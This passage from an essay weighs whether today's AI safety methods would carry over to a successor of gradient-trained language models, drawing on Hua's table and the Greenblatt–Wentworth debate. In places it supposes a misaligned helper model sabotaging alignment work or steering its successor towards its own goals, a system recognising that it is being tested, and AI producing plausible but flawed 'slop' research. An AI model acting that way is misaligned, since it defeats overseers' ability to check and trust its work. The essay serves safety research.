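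AI systems that do research could make all these forecasts wrong. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. According to Huxiu, he is extrapolating from what happened in mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved problems for more than a year, and when the loss reached about 0.76, solutions started to appear one after another in the company's internal chat.

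Some evidence suggests that AI is already helping with research. The same article gives figures from an OpenAI report on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Agents completed 23% of them independently in March 2026 and 46% in October. One researcher working on the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra said a key insight came from a discussion with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and another said one of their ideas worked only after Codex suggested a change. METR estimates that the capabilities of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Its researchers think AI's help with research is probably an important cause but can't rule out other causes.

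If the search for new designs also sped up by a factor of 1.9, five calendar years would count as 9.5 in Laplace's rule. The chance that gradient-trained networks remain the frontier design for those five years would fall from 75% to 61%, and the ten-year chance would fall from 60% to 44%. With a tenfold speed-up, the chances would be 23% over five years and 13% over ten.

Those figures are based on the assumption that faster research brings a replacement closer, which is not obvious. Pachocki was talking about better pretraining, which gives developers less reason to look for a replacement. By Alexander's argument, an avalanche of such improvements would prolong the use of gradient descent even as it changed the architecture several times. But the same automated researchers could also test designs that people had never had time to try. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the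 companies ask them to work on.

### What a break would cost

Tim Hua, who thinks much of today's safety research would survive a change of design, planned to work on aligning language models and wanted to check that the work would not be wasted. Language models here means systems that developers pretrain on large amounts of data and then fine-tune or train by reinforcement learning, using gradient descent throughout. Hua lists several possible successors, and they depart from that description in different ways:

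| Possible successor | Would gradient descent still supply most of its ability? | Safety work that would suffer first |
|---|---|---|
| A model that gains most of its skills by updating a memory | No | Tests before release, because the system keeps changing |
| A network combined with a symbolic program | Partly | Tools that read activations, which cover only the network |
| A system that learns to act before it learns much about the world | Probably | Work that relies on human-like habits learned from text |
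| Many models that are far more capable together than alone | Yes | Tests of one model at a time |
| A system whose parameters another AI adjusts directly | No | Arguments about what the training rewarded |

The second and third columns are only rough judgements, but they show that a design that departs further from gradient descent does not necessarily do more damage to safety research. A large group of ordinary language models, for example, could undermine many current tests without any new training method.

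The behavioural tests would carry over, and so would the software for running them, including AI agents that audit other models. Researchers could also reuse environments with deliberate loopholes to see what a new system does after it learns to exploit them.

Hua expects interpretability to transfer to new designs better than one might think. Methods like sparse autoencoders describe a system's activity with a few components at a time. This should suit a general AI of any design, because it should need only a small part of its knowledge for any one task. If different systems also learn similar representations, researchers might be able to translate a new system's activity into the concepts of a language model they already understand. The evidence for this convergence is fragile, so this is more a hope than a forecast. Hua sees no principled reason to expect steering vectors to transfer,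 although they did work on Mamba.

Repeating earlier experiments on a new design could also give misleading results. Researchers often train a model to misbehave so that they can study it, but this misbehaviour may not resemble the kind that would arise on its own. The difference could be greater in an unfamiliar design. The new system might also be better at recognising when it is being tested.

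Hua's indirect route, in which language models help to build and oversee their successors, depends on how well aligned those models are. A badly misaligned model could sabotage the work or steer the successor towards its own goals. The helpers must also try hard on problems where nobody can easily check the answer, and admit when they have failed. Better-aligned models may also speed up construction of the dangerous successor, which Hua treats as the usual difficulty that safety research can advance capabilities.

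Hua is arguing that $s$, the value people can salvage in the earlier formula, is high, but a lack of time could make it low. Researchers needed about a year to adapt the main interpretability tools to Mamba, which was not a frontier system. Alexander points out that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, mostly because developers had to scale up, and that a new design could skip most of that wait because the computing power now exists. If Byrnes is also right that an unimpressive version could be very close to a dangerous one, there may be almost no time to rerun anything. In that case, direct transfer would be worth little beyond the tests of behaviour, and much would depend on whether existing language models are good enough to help.

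### Whether safety work has to outlast the current approach

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, and John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in 2025 about whether gradient-trained networks will remain the frontier design. The exchange took place in the comments on an essay in which Wentworth warned that work on the easier parts of a problem often does not fit the eventual solution to the hard part.

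Greenblatt replied that many fields have no single hard part. Progress in AI capabilities, for example, comes from better data, attention layers, optimisers and hardware, which people can improve separately and then combine. Even a large change like Mamba reuses many older components. He thought the gains mostly multiply. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments support him only in part, because some of the improvements they tested overlapped.

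Wentworth answered that deep learning looks like this because somebody has already solved its central problem, and that nobody has done the same for alignment. Greenblatt replied that many people failed to notice when that problem was solved, and some may still not have noticed, so it can be reasonable to bet on an approach that doesn't obviously suffice. A mechanical engineer who joined the discussion took a position between the two. The engineer said that when designing something new, like a surgical robot, the bottleneck is working out what the machine must do, since the best design is useless if the requirements are wrong. In a mature branch of engineering, the engineer said, most of the work is making small improvements.

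Their main disagreement was about when the approach will change. Wentworth found it extremely obvious that some change will invalidate large amounts of safety research before superintelligence arrives. Greenblatt thought such a change might well not come before AI can replace people at all intellectual work, including safety research. If he is right, today's safety methods only have to make the first AIs that can do this work trustworthy, and those AIs can handle later changes.

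Wentworth thinks that plan fails because of what he calls slop, work that looks fine on a quick review but isn't. An AI might produce alignment research that seems sound to its users but does not hold for later designs. To recognise the flaw, people would need to understand for themselves how results generalise beyond the current approach. They would also need to know that the AI's more powerful successors would stay aligned, and by then they would already have solved the core of the problem.

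Greenblatt doubts that people must be able to check this kind of research. They might judge an AI's honesty, taste and reasoning on other work and decide to trust it, much as they might trust another group of humans. He guessed that careful and laborious use of current methods could reduce the risk of handing over to superintelligence to perhaps 25%, and could imagine being persuaded of a considerably lower figure. A 25% risk would still be very large.

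Trusting the AI because its other work is good is reasonable when failures show up in that work. The case is weaker if the AI is simply mistaken about future designs, since an honest researcher with excellent judgement can make that mistake too. *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* suggests a more modest test for current research: whether it leads to a better approach. Research could pass that test and still be obsolete in ten years. The paper's author had asked Wentworth about natural abstraction, the idea that many different minds would settle on the same concepts. Wentworth did not consider it the right approach to alignment and guessed that the right one might be three approaches away, but he thought natural abstraction was likely to lead to an approach closer to the right one.

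Near the end of the exchange, Greenblatt raised the possibility that people could deliberately build superhuman AI with deep learning, because they have tools for it, even if another design were more competitive. Wentworth granted that someone could try but thought it very unlikely. The difficulty is that forgoing a more competitive design can require much more compute. A developer that refuses to loop a model's layers may need fairly little extra compute, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that one that had refused the transformer in 2017 would have needed about 77 times as much to keep up.
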